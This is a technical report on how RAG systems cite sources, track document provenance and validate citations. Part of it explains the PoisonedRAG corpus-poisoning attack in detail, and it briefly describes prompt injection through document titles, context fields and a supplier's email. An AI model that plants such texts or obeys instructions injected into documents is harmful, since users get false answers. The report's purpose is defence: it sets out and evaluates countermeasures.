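A RAG system usually has passages from its own search instead of complete documents. Anthropic's *Search results* documentation describes a variant for this case. The server supplies each result with a source, a title and one or more blocks of text. When the model cites a result, the response includes that source and title unchanged, along with the text and position of the cited blocks. The source can be a web address or any stable internal name. For D1, the name could include the version, so that the reference still identifies the right text after the policy changes.

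The model can cite only whole blocks here. In one of Anthropic's examples, the answer states that requests need an access key, but the quotation also includes the limits on how many requests a customer may send, because both facts are in the same block. If the server put a ten-page policy into one block, every citation to it would return all ten pages. Smaller blocks give more precise quotations, but they also make it easier to quote a rule without its exceptions.

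When results come from a tool, Anthropic doesn't allow other kinds of content beside them and suggests putting any supporting text inside one of the results. Developers should be careful about adding their own notes this way, because the model can cite a note, and the employee will then see the developer's words quoted as if they came from the document.

### What Anthropic guarantees

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* documentation stated that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", a promise Anthropic had also made in August 2025. It gave the reason that software parses the citations and extracts the quoted text. By November 2026, the page no longer included that sentence or the surrounding comparison with prompt-based methods. The page still describes the same parsing, so the removal doesn't show that the pointers are no longer guaranteed to be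 valid. A company that depends on them can check them with the character comparison described above, which takes only a few lines of code.

Anthropic promised, at most, that the citations' pointers would be valid. Because the software copies the cited text, the quotations are also exact, at least relative to the text that Anthropic's software extracted. Anthropic did not promise that the quoted text supports the claim or comes from a source with any authority. Its launch announcement (Anthropic, 2025) went further, describing references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses", but copying a passage accurately doesn't show that the model used it.

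Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that a citation will be present. The November page explains how to extract separate facts from a document by asking for one line per field, such as "return_period: 30 days", with a citation for each line. It tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. It also warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common text format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. Such a request succeeds without an error, so a server that doesn't count the citations won't detect that they are missing.

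Published evidence on the feature's benefits comes mostly from Anthropic and its customers. In the announcement, the head of Endex, which builds agents for financial firms, says that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The figure combines two problems, and the announcement gives no sample size. Still, one would expect invented sources to drop to zero, since the feature has no field in which the model could write one.

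### Cohere's citations and lists of permitted IDs

Cohere, another model provider, builds citations into its chat service. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations* documentation, each citation gives start and end positions in the answer, not in the source. For "You have 30 days to return a faulty laptop", the citation might cover characters 9 to 16, which are "30 days", and list D1 as the source. The employee can see which words the reference is meant to support, but has to search D1 for the evidence. The server can choose the document IDs or let Cohere generate them, and the response includes a copy of the document the server supplied.

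By default, the model writes the whole answer and adds the citations afterwards. In a faster mode, which Cohere describes as slightly less precise, it adds them as it writes. The default may well match words to sources better, but the model looks for a source for "30 days" only after writing the figure.

A developer can get a similar result from many other services by restricting the output to a list of permitted IDs. In Anthropic's version, described in its *Structured outputs* documentation, the developer supplies a schema, which might require a field called `evidence_id` to contain E1, E2 or E3. The service turns the schema into a grammar and prevents the model from generating text that the grammar doesn't allow. Anthropic returns an error if a request combines structured outputs with Citations.

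The server still has to check each ID it receives, because the output may not match the schema. The model may refuse the request, and a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The answer may reach its length limit and break off. The service may also change the capitalisation of a permitted value, so IDs should never differ only in capitals.

The library citeformer applies the same restriction across several providers. On self-hosted models, it blocks every token that would lead to an unlisted ID by setting its probability to zero. For OpenAI, Gemini and Mistral, it relies on the provider's schema checks, and for Anthropic it relies on Citations. According to citeformer's *Guarantees* page, when a prompt demanded sources 7 and 8 but only six existed, an unrestricted model cited both, while the restricted model could not. The project also reports no invented sources in 40 test runs. These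 are its own tests, and they mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

If a model must choose an ID from a list for every sentence and no passage is relevant, it has to cite an irrelevant one, as citeformer's developers acknowledge. The list should include a "no source" option. Citeformer also has a setting that limits each sentence to 240 characters, so that small models don't keep writing without reaching the citation, but this can cut a longer sentence off mid-clause.

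| Approach | What the model produces | What software fills in | Smallest citable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference as ordinary text | Title, address and quotation | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic, documents | Internal marks | Document number, position, quotation | A sentence, or a block set by the developer |
| Anthropic, search results | Citations of blocks | Source, title, position, quotation | A block set by the developer |
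| Cohere | Citations of documents | ID, position in the answer, copy of the document | A document as supplied |
| Permitted IDs | An ID from the list | Whatever the server looks up | A passage with its own ID |

### A version for any provider

A company can also build the mechanism itself with any model that can follow a simple output format. The server needs an evidence ID for each passage and a table of what each ID refers to.

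```
function answer(question, user):
    table = {}                            # never leaves the server
    for passage in search(question, readable_by=user):
        table[new_random_id()] = passage  # title, link, version, text

    draft = ask_model(question, each ID in table with its text)
    # draft: a list of sentences, each with the IDs it cites

    for sentence in draft:
        for id in sentence.ids:
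            if id not in table:
                return retry_or_withhold()

    for sentence in draft:
        show_as_plain_text(sentence.text)
        for id in sentence.ids:
            show_reference(table[id].title, table[id].link, table[id].text)
```

The model receives the text of D1 with an ID such as K7Q2MX, but not the document's link. If it returns an ID that isn't in the table, the server prompts the model again or withholds the answer. Deleting only the bad ID would leave the employee with an unsourced claim, so a server that does this should at least mark the claim as uncited.

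Simple numbers would also work as IDs, but a model that wrote 2 instead of 1 would produce a valid reference to the wrong document. Six random characters from a set of 32 allow about 1.07 billion combinations. If only three are in use, a random error will almost certainly match none of them, so the check will catch it. Random IDs don't help if the model accurately copies the ID of the wrong document.

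New IDs for each request also prevent old ones from resolving. A follow-up question may bring the previous answer back into the conversation, so the server should remove that answer's IDs or keep the earlier table for displaying it. The supplier can't write D1's current ID into D3, because the server creates it only after the question arrives. But fresh IDs don't prevent citation laundering, because the supplier can still use the email to ask the model to cite "the official policy", and the model can find the right ID by reading the passages.

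Random IDs also fit poorly with a schema that lists the permitted values. Anthropic compiles each new schema before its first use, which adds a delay, and keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use. A list of random IDs would change with every request, so the delay would recur each time. The developer can put fixed labels such as E1 to E10 in the schema and assign them to new passages for each request, but this loses the protection against slips. The alternative is to leave the IDs out of the schema and rely on the check against the table.

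The server shows each sentence as plain text because the model could otherwise still write its own links, as EchoLeak made clear. It has to show titles as plain text too, since whoever wrote a document may have put formatting in its title.

### How a valid pointer can mislead

Suppose the assistant answers "You have 30 days" and cites the first sentence of D1, "This policy covers company equipment." The document number is right and the quotation is exact, but the sentence doesn't support the claim. Anthropic reports that its feature finds relevant quotations more often than prompts do, and claims in its announcement that the feature improves recall by up to 15% over most custom systems. It could still choose a bad quotation in a particular answer. Catching the error requires comparing the claim with the cited passage, which CiteGuard-RAG does before releasing an answer.

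A relevant sentence can also mislead when quoted alone. If D1 went on to exclude refurbished laptops, the quotation about 30 days would still be exact, but it would mislead an employee with a refurbished laptop. The server has the rest of the document, so it can show the sentences on either side of the quotation without using the model.

Answers can include claims with no citation. In one example from Anthropic's *Citations* notebook of worked examples, a customer of a fictional pet shop has just placed an order and asks for the tracking number. The answer cites the shop's help page for the rules on tracking numbers, then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. This inference is sensible, and no help page could contain it. But an invented return period could appear in the same way, and the response would show only that a citation was absent.

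Uncited material is common. Amani and colleagues split answers into claims and compared them with the pages the search returned. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages the answer never cited, and at least 15 to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. The unsupported claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Language models did the scoring, and their ratings of answer quality agreed only moderately with people's, so the difference is more informative than the exact scores.

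A server can easily find sentences without citations, but deciding which of them need one is harder. If every sentence had to have a citation, the server would reject the remark about shipping, greetings and requests for clarification. A narrower rule could require a citation for any sentence that contains a number, date or condition. That would catch an uncited "90 days" and let most harmless remarks through, but it would miss "You can return it whenever you like."

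A developer can attach a title and a `context` field to a document. The model sees both but can't cite them. In another of the notebook's examples, the context field warns that an article is a year out of date, and the model correctly passes the warning on to the customer, without a citation. The company could use the same field to mark D2 as superseded, which might well stop the assistant from answering "14 days". But the employee couldn't check where the warning came from, and the model might ignore it. Anthropic's standard example fills the field with "This is a trustworthy document." The model may take this into account, but no software enforces it. If D2 should never be used for current questions, the server should leave it out of the request.

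The server fills in the title of each reference, but the document's author may have written that title. The notebook's sample code takes each title from the first line of the file, which is reasonable for help pages that the company wrote itself. If the server used an email's subject line as its title, the supplier could call D3 "Official returns policy", and the reference would show that title beside an exact quotation and a working link. It is safer to build the title from facts that the server itself recorded when the document arrived, such as "Email from an outside supplier, received 3 March". The subject line can appear below it, clearly labelled as the sender's wording.

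The same applies to anything else in the table that comes from the document, including author names and dates inside a file. A title or context field can also contain instructions. The model reads these fields along with the body, but citations never quote them, so a reader who checks every reference won't find the instructions.

**Errors in text extraction.** The software copies the text it extracted, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. In the notebook's PDF example, "self-improvement" is split across two lines, and the extraction replaces its hyphen with an invisible control character, so the formatted reference reads "selfimprovement". That error is harmless, but errors in a policy table are riskier. If extraction mixed up two rows and placed "30 days" next to "phone" and "14 days" next to "laptop", the assistant would answer a question about the laptop with "14 days"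 and quote the extracted text exactly. The employee could discover the error only by opening the PDF and finding the right row, with just a page number as a guide.

The end page in a citation is exclusive, so a quotation from page 1 has a start page of 1 and an end page of 2. An interface that printed both would wrongly send readers to "pages 1–2". Scanned pages have no extractable text, so the model can't cite them. If the current policy is a scan and the old one is not, the assistant can quote only the old one.

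Suppose the assistant answers "You have 90 days" and cites the supplier's email (D3). The citation is valid, so no version of the mechanism would reject it, whether Anthropic, Cohere or the company's own server creates it.

If the model cites D1 for "90 days" instead, the copied text is more useful. An interface that shows the quotation puts "You have 90 days" directly above "You may return a faulty laptop within 30 days", and most employees would notice the mismatch without opening the policy. Software has already copied the text, so showing it takes almost no extra work.

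When the answer cites D3, the quotation agrees with the answer, and the only problem is where D3 came from. The server can display that origin or refuse to accept outside emails as evidence on company policy, but only if it has correctly recorded where the email came from.

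## PoisonedRAG: false documents with a genuine record of origin

A server can correctly record a document's origin and still help deliver a wrong answer, because the document may have been false when it arrived. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted a few texts in collections of millions and got language models to answer selected questions the way the researchers chose. The texts made false statements and gave the model no instructions.

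### Two conditions for a planted text

The attacker in this experiment picks a question and a wrong answer in advance, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", but can't read the collection or query the model that answers. A planted text has to meet two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the search includes the text among the passages sent to the model. The *generation condition* is that a model reading only this text gives the wrong answer. A text that meets the second condition is also more likely to produce the wrong answer when the model reads it with other passages.

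Neither condition is enough alone. On one collection, the search nearly always found texts built only for retrieval, but they produced the chosen answer just 1% of the time. Texts built only to mislead succeeded only 69% of the time, because the search missed about half of them. Texts that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time. Even without its instruction to the assistant, the supplier's email (D3) could meet both conditions, because it is about returning laptops and gives a period of 90 days.

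Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions per collection and planted five texts for each question. The system retrieved five passages per question. The table gives results for an attacker who knew nothing about the search software.

| Collection | Texts | Correct answers without an attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
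| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

These figures don't show that models favor false statements over true ones, because the model usually saw only planted passages. The attack planted five texts for each question and the system retrieved five passages, so 96% of those retrieved for the Natural Questions targets were planted. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead, only about a tenth were planted, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

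Zou and colleagues tried three defences besides retrieving more passages. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts had no effect, because no two planted texts were identical. Filtering out texts to which a language model assigns low probability also failed, because the planted texts were fluent and the filter would have removed many legitimate texts along with them.

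An operator who tested the assistant with a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack. In a check on 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, planted texts came up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### Newer attacks and defences

PoisonedRAG tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) tested PoisonedRAG's planted texts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a newer but very small model, which gave the attacker's answer to 98 of 100 questions. That result doesn't show how a current frontier model would do. A better model could reject the false answer "Tim Cook" from its own knowledge, but it has no independent knowledge of a company's returns policy.

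Attacks have since come to need fewer planted texts and to pursue broader goals. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers study attacks meant to affect many questions that the attacker doesn't know in advance, or to extract unknown records. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

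Detection has improved, at least against known attacks. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested two published methods for finding the passages behind a bad answer. They used 1,000 retrieved passages, half of them planted. RAGForensics, which asks a language model to judge each passage, found 96% of the planted passages but also flagged 13% of the legitimate ones. RAGOrigin, which combines several scores, found nearly all the planted passages and flagged only 1% of the legitimate ones. All the planted texts came from the original PoisonedRAG attack, so nobody had written them to evade these detectors.

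### What the server can record at intake

When a document arrives, the server can identify which connection delivered it and which account was logged in, and store both in the provenance record. The records for the three documents might look like this, with invented dates and shortened hashes.

| Field | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Policy site | Policy site | Employee's mailbox |
| Author or uploader | Policy office | Policy office | Outside supplier |
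| Version | 2, current | 1, replaced by version 2 | None |
| Received | 10 January 2026 | 4 May 2023 | 3 March 2026 |
| Content hash | 7c1e… | b940… | 52fa… |
| Who may read it | All staff | All staff | The employee and the supplier |

The version field needs human input. If the policy office uploads D1 as a new file, the server has no record that D1 replaces D2 unless someone adds one. The date is a poor substitute, because D3 is the newest of the three, and D2 would look new if the company moved its files to another system.

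Author and uploader should be separate fields where possible. If the employee saves D3 in the policy folder, the employee is the uploader and the supplier is still the author.

Published designs record less than the table lists. Kapelinski and Kreutz's RAGtrap stores a signed record of each passage's address, supplier, hash, time and any detector verdicts. It leaves version history to the surrounding software and has no field for access rights. Each record takes 575 bytes, or 575 MB per million passages.

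### How a record gets lost

The first risk is that splitting a document separates some passages from its record. If the server cuts D2 into four passages and copies the record only to the first, the passage that contains "14 days" has no recorded version. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government assistants, gives each passage the trust label of its document. It then combines labels much as FIDES does, so an answer is never more trusted than its least trusted passage.

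Inheritance assumes that a document has one author. If a policy page also contains a visitor's comment, the comment inherits the page's label. Recording the supplier of each passage can solve this problem. Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents that mixed Wikipedia text with planted passages, then tried to remove the planted ones. Deleting every affected document removed all 618 planted passages but also 672 harmless ones. Deleting by recorded supplier removed only the 618 planted passages. But the researchers knew which passages were planted and assigned the suppliers accordingly. A real server would have to work out who wrote each paragraph of a page.

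Summaries are harder to trace because they are new text. If a model condenses D1 and D2 into "Return periods have ranged from 14 to 30 days", the hash of that sentence matches neither document. The server has to list both as parents when it stores the summary, since it can't recover them later from the wording. In RAGtrap's tests, a lookup by hash traced 99% of planted passages to their source when the researchers had altered none of them, 69% when they had altered about three in ten, and 50% when they had altered half. An investigator can avoid this loss by working from the stored passage, which requires the server to log the IDs of the passages behind each answer.

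Merging identical texts can also make the record of their origin misleading. Suppose the supplier quotes a sentence from D1, and the server, to save space, keeps one copy with one record. Either the official sentence then appears to come from the supplier, or the supplier's copy appears official. RAGtrap keeps both records, and a lookup returns no source when they disagree, which happened with five of the 500 planted passages.

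### What hashes and signatures establish

Nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the server recomputes D1's content hash and gets the stored value, the text has not changed since intake.

A digital signature ties a record to the holder of the private key that signed it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed fields are unaltered. In RAGtrap the server signs, so the signature shows that the server made the record and that nobody has edited it since. RAGShield has the publisher sign instead, which shows that the text came from whoever holds the publisher's key. Kapelinski and Kreutz warn that a signed record still passes the check after someone attaches it to a different passage. The server must also recompute the passage's hash to catch the switch.

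D1, D2 and D3 can all pass these checks. D2 is the policy office's text, unchanged since 2023, and D3 is the supplier's email. The signatures don't establish that 14 days is current, that 90 days is true, or that a supplier has the authority to decide the matter.

Patil claims a more general result for collections in which some documents are signed. If a share *p* of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker can't forge one, then

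attack success ≤ (1 − *p*) × attack success without the defence

The formula treats attack success as proportional to the share of unsigned documents, which PoisonedRAG's results contradict. With 99% of documents signed and PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate, the formula would give a limit of about 1%. But the 500 texts planted in Natural Questions make up only 0.02% of that collection, so they would easily fit in the unsigned 1% and could succeed as often as before. The formula is safe only at *p* = 1, when the server accepts no unsigned documents.

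Signatures don't stop attackers who have valid keys. In Patil's test, the signature check alone blocked every attack by outsiders. Insider attacks succeeded on 8% of questions, or 11% when the insider adapted to the defence, the same as with no defence.

Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a talk transcript, describes a system that would give each segment of a document a cryptographic key and keep an index of the keys, so that an answer could be traced back to its segments. The system would decline to answer if someone had tampered with a segment after the system registered it. This is narrower than the evidence of truth that the name suggests.

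The talk specifies no message format and reports no tests. The speaker hopes the method will stop 58 to 60% of attacks and says it can't catch information that was already corrupt when the system registered it. PoisonedRAG's texts are false from the start, so the method would not block any of them, although the trail would help an operator find and delete them afterwards. For example, an answer of "90 days" could come with a valid proof that traces it to D3.

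Related proposals use similar language. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) specifies signed receipts that let an auditor verify which sources an answer cited. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a protocol for verifying the numbers in a model's answers. Comparing a figure with its source would catch a model that turned 30 into 90, but it would not catch one that copied the 90 from D3, because the figures would match.

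### Which source may settle the question

Whether a source may decide a question depends on rules that people make, and the server can apply those rules only if someone writes them down. One common form is the trust tier, a score for each kind of source. RAGShield has five, from 1.0 for statutes and regulations and 0.8 for official agency publications down to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. It multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its tier τ, raised to an adjustable power α:

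weighted score = similarity × τ^α

Here is the laptop question with invented similarities and α = 1.

| Document | Similarity | Tier | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.656 |
| D2 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.672 |
| D3 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 |

The supplier's email drops from first place to last. But the superseded policy still ranks above the current one, because both come from the same office. Weighting also changes the order without removing anything, so D3 would still reach the model if the system retrieved three passages and only three were available. RAGShield therefore also sets a minimum tier of 0.3 for questions about procedures and 0.8 for legal and medical ones. That would remove D3, though a public comment would barely qualify for a question about procedures.

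RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide that relies largely on vendors' websites, lists citation counts, institutional affiliation and topical match among the signals for scoring trustworthiness. Topical match is a bad signal against poisoning, because attackers write their texts to match the topic in order to meet the retrieval condition.

A single score per source also ignores the question. D3 is a poor source on company policy, but it is the best one on what the supplier is offering. An allowlist, which names the permitted sources, can take this into account if it has a separate entry for each subject. Suppose the policy office belongs to the human resources department (HR), and the company decides that only HR policy may settle a return period. The server then selects documents in three steps before the model reads anything:

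1. It identifies the subject of the question as a return period and looks up who may settle it.
2. It removes every document that HR did not issue, which excludes D3.
3. It removes every document that a later version has replaced, which excludes D2.

Only D1 remains, so the model outputs "30 days". The result doesn't depend on the model identifying which document to trust, and the supplier can't change it by rewording the email. The same rule handles both the forgotten policy page and the hostile email, although only the email was an attack.

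The first step is the least certain. "Can I still send this laptop back after six weeks?" doesn't contain the words "return period", so the server needs a classifier or a broad list of phrases to recognise the topic. If it fails to do so, the question may fall under a looser rule that admits D3. The company also has to update the list of responsible offices when departments reorganise.

### Where the rule fails

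*An insider edits D1.* Someone in the policy office changes 30 days to 90 and publishes the page as version 3. Every field in the new record is correct, including the signature. The version rule now helps the insider by removing the true text as out of date.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separate controls for insiders, such as division of duties, approval procedures and audit logs. In this case a second person would have to approve any change to a return period. Patil suggests pinning the hash, so that the server rejects a document whose text has changed. Legitimate updates change the hash too, so somebody would still have to approve each new hash.

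RAGShield also looks for contradictions by comparing a new document with established official ones and flagging it if their embeddings are similar but not nearly identical. D1 probably met this condition when it replaced D2, so the check may flag many genuine policy changes. Patil reports no false positives, but the test used 500 Wikipedia passages, which don't replace one another as policies do.

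Patil reports that no attacks succeeded against the full system in the main test. This is weak evidence, because attacks on the undefended system succeeded for only 8 to 13% of questions, far below the rates Zou and colleagues found. Patil also simulated the signatures and the competing defences. Insiders who edited existing documents still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

*A trusted site hosts other people's text.* RAGtrap's sample record identifies the supplier of a text only by the site's domain name. A visitor's comment under a company's returns policy would then count as the company's own statement. Wikipedia has the same problem on a larger scale, since false edits and careful articles come from the same domain. Importing only the main text of a page helps if the import software can reliably separate it from the comments.

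Domains can also change owners. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite research on two public image collections whose entries pointed to web addresses, some on expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have registered enough of those domains to control 0.01% of each collection, about half the share that PoisonedRAG's texts had in Natural Questions. An allowlist therefore needs to check who owns a domain as well as its name.

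*No trusted source covers the question.* Suppose the employee asks about returning a faulty desk chair, which HR policy doesn't mention. The allowlist leaves no documents. The server can report that it found no policy, which is honest but unhelpful, or it can fall back on other sources. An automatic fallback invites attackers to plant answers to questions that official documents leave open. A safer fallback tells the employee who is making the offer: "I found no company policy. In an email, an outside supplier offers 90 days."

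### Answering from each passage separately

On the open web, most questions have no official authority to settle them. The main defense against poisoning there is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. RobustRAG is an early example. *RADAR* (2026) also starts with one answer per document, then discards uninformative answers and uses a second model to determine which of the rest agree and which contradict one another.

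As in the map-reduce pattern, a planted text then determines only its own answer.

With a simple vote, this gives an exact guarantee. Let *v*₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer before an attack and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who replaces at most *m* of the retrieved passages can take *m* votes from the leader and give *m* to the runner-up. The leader therefore stays ahead if

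*v*₁ − *v*₂ > 2*m*

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which seven give the answer as 30 days, one gives 14 days and two give no answer. The 30-day answer leads by six votes, so replacing any two passages cannot change the result. Replacing three could produce a tie at four votes each. The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if most legitimate passages are out of date, the vote will still return the outdated answer.

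In PoisonedRAG's main experiment this condition did not hold. Nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so a vote among them would have chosen the attacker's answer. Retrieving 50 passages with five planted ones would help, but the inequality then requires a lead of at least 11 votes. Many of the other 45 may not address the question, so a majority of unplanted passages isn't enough. The unplanted passages that do give an answer have to agree and outnumber the planted ones by that margin.

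Patil's simulated version of RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks, or one question in 200, but failed when planted passages formed a majority of those retrieved. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose another way of combining passages, with a proof of robustness. They observe that existing defences often lack such proofs and become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject, as is normal with a company's private documents.

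The extra model calls take time. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured 1.7 seconds per passage when RAGForensics sent each passage in a separate request to a three-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. That was a different task, but at the same speed, ten passages would take 17 seconds if processed one after another. Processing them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. RADAR's comparisons between answers add to this, and ten answers form 45 pairs.

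Some questions also can't be answered when each passage is read separately. If D1 gives the return period and another policy states when the period starts, the employee needs both passages to work out the last day for returning the laptop. HotpotQA consists largely of questions that need facts from more than one article. A system could collect the facts and have a model combine them at the end, but a false fact could then affect the answer, and the vote would no longer guarantee the result.

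Voting works badly for the company's assistant. D1, D2 and D3 each give a different answer, so each answer gets one vote, and two more emails from the supplier would make 90 days win. The server can prevent that by using its provenance records to count one vote per supplier instead of one per passage. On the web, the same attacker can publish under several domain names, so getting around a count by domain costs only the registration fees.

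## CiteGuard-RAG: checking each citation before the answer is released

A model can misstate its sources even when they are the right ones. With only D1 in the prompt, it can still write "90 days" or add a condition that D1 doesn't contain. In *CiteGuard-RAG*, Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compares each sentence of a draft with the passage it cites before the user sees anything. They built it for questions about housing law, where a wrong answer could lead to a tenant losing their home.

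### From question to released answer

The server splits the documents into passages of up to 600 tokens and searches them in two ways. The keyword search favours passages that contain the words of the question, especially rare ones. The vector search compares embeddings, so it can match "send back" with "return". The server rescales both results to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = 0.65 × vector score + 0.35 × keyword score

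It then removes near-duplicates and gives the model up to four passages as numbered blocks. The prompt tells the model to answer only from these blocks, cite them by number, and refuse if they don't contain enough information.

The draft stays on the server while a validator checks it sentence by sentence. Each citation must refer to one of the supplied blocks, and each sentence must resemble the passage it cites. The validator measures resemblance by comparing embeddings and by counting shared words:

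overlap = distinct words in both the sentence and the passage / distinct words in the sentence

A sentence passes if its overlap is at least 0.10 or its embedding similarity is at least 0.40. If the draft fails, the model tries once more with a stricter prompt and feedback on what went wrong. It also tries again if it refused to answer despite strong evidence from the search. If the second draft fails too, the user receives a fixed message that the document doesn't contain enough information.

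These thresholds are very low. Suppose the assistant writes "You have 90 days to return a faulty laptop" and cites D1's sentence "You may return a faulty laptop within 30 days." Six of the nine words match, so the overlap is 0.67. "You may not return a faulty laptop within 30 days" scores 0.90, because only "not" is missing from D1. The validator can catch a sentence about a different subject, but it can easily miss a wrong number or a negation. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may miss complex reasoning and suggest stronger methods for later versions.

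### The housing-law test

The main test has 150 questions about 18 housing-law documents from several US states and cities. The documents contain answers to 123 of the questions, and the system should refuse the other 27. CiteGuard-RAG found the right evidence for 99.1% of questions and gave correct, grounded answers to 98.3%. It wrongly refused 1.8% of the answerable questions and correctly refused 96.4% of the unanswerable ones. Two models, Mistral and Qwen, produced identical scores.

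The scores are probably optimistic. Barua and colleagues tried several combinations of embedding model, passage length and search weights, which found the right evidence for 84.6 to 99.1% of questions. They reported the best combination as their final system, but don't report testing it on new housing-law questions. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. For example, 121 correct answers out of 123 would be 98.4%, and 147 out of 150 would be 98.0%.

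The only baselines are versions of the same system with a component changed or removed. With validation switched off, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.7% and the share of valid citations from 98.3% to 12.3%. Barua and colleagues conclude that validation is the main safeguard against unsupported answers. But the full system regenerated only 0.9% of its answers. If nearly every first draft passed the check, removing it should have changed very few answers. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of validation.

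### Privacy policies and contracts

Barua and colleagues also tested the system on 200 PrivacyQA questions about companies' privacy policies and 50 CUAD questions about finding particular clauses in contracts. They didn't run a version without validation on either set.

| | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Search found the evidence | 99.1% | 93.4% | 100% |
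| Valid citations | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers with evidence support | 98.3% | 81.3% | 36.0% |
| Correct answers | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 96.4% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| Drafts regenerated | 0.9% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

The researchers conclude that finding evidence and citing it validly carried over to new kinds of document better than extracting answers and refusing when appropriate. This is expected from the design, because a citation is valid if its number matches a supplied block. That test is close to pointer validity, and software can apply it in the same way to a lease or a privacy policy. Extracting an answer depends on how the documents present information, and contracts often spread a clause over several places. Refusal depends on thresholds the researchers set in pilot runs.

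The CUAD percentages are consistent with a set of 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions. If so, the system refused 14 of the 25 answerable questions. The accuracy figure also appears to count correct refusals. If it does, a system that refused every question would have scored 50%, only four points less than CiteGuard-RAG.

The support figures also depend on the validator, because Barua and colleagues count an answer as supported if it passes the same word and embedding checks. An independent judge would have made a better test. On PrivacyQA, the 81.3% of answers with support and the 18.7% of wrongful refusals add up to 100%, so the system apparently either refused an answerable question or gave an answer that counted as supported. By this measure no PrivacyQA answer contained an unsupported claim, yet 22% were wrong or went beyond the evidence by the benchmark's broader standard.

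### Four ways to test support

The simplest test compares a quotation with its source, character by character. It reliably catches an altered number inside the quotation, but not a claim that goes further than the quoted words. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and to give a verbatim quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figure for full support was 75.6%. Most of the other claims had partial support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation mentioned only the aspirin, not the twelfth week.

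A strict comparison can also reject good quotations. 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched once Zhang and colleagues ignored differences such as capitalization and minor symbols.

A similarity test, like CiteGuard-RAG's, tolerates such differences but mostly measures whether two texts share a topic. Entailment models instead estimate whether one text implies another. Such a model should accept "You can send back a broken laptop after two weeks" as following from "You may return a faulty laptop within 30 days", and reject "You have 90 days". A fourth option is to have a second language model read the claim and the passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim.

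Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, compared these methods on ChatGPT answers, some of which contained subtle factual errors. Sinha set the threshold for each method except the language model judge to catch about 95% of the bad answers.

| Method | Bad answers caught | Sound answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, BGE-base embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| Similarity, OpenAI embeddings | 94.9% | 100% |
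| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

CiteGuard-RAG uses BGE-base as its embedding model. A looser threshold like CiteGuard-RAG's rejects fewer sound answers but lets more bad ones through. Sinha made bad answers by swapping in the answer to another question, and a combination of similarity and entailment scores caught 95.8% of them while rejecting no sound answers. A validator tested only on such crude errors will therefore look much better than it is.

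Entailment models are still useful when speed and cost matter. *VeriCite* (2025) found that checking with an entailment model produced better answers and citations than having the small model that wrote the answer check its own work. A larger language model can follow more complicated reasoning, but it tends to make two kinds of mistakes.

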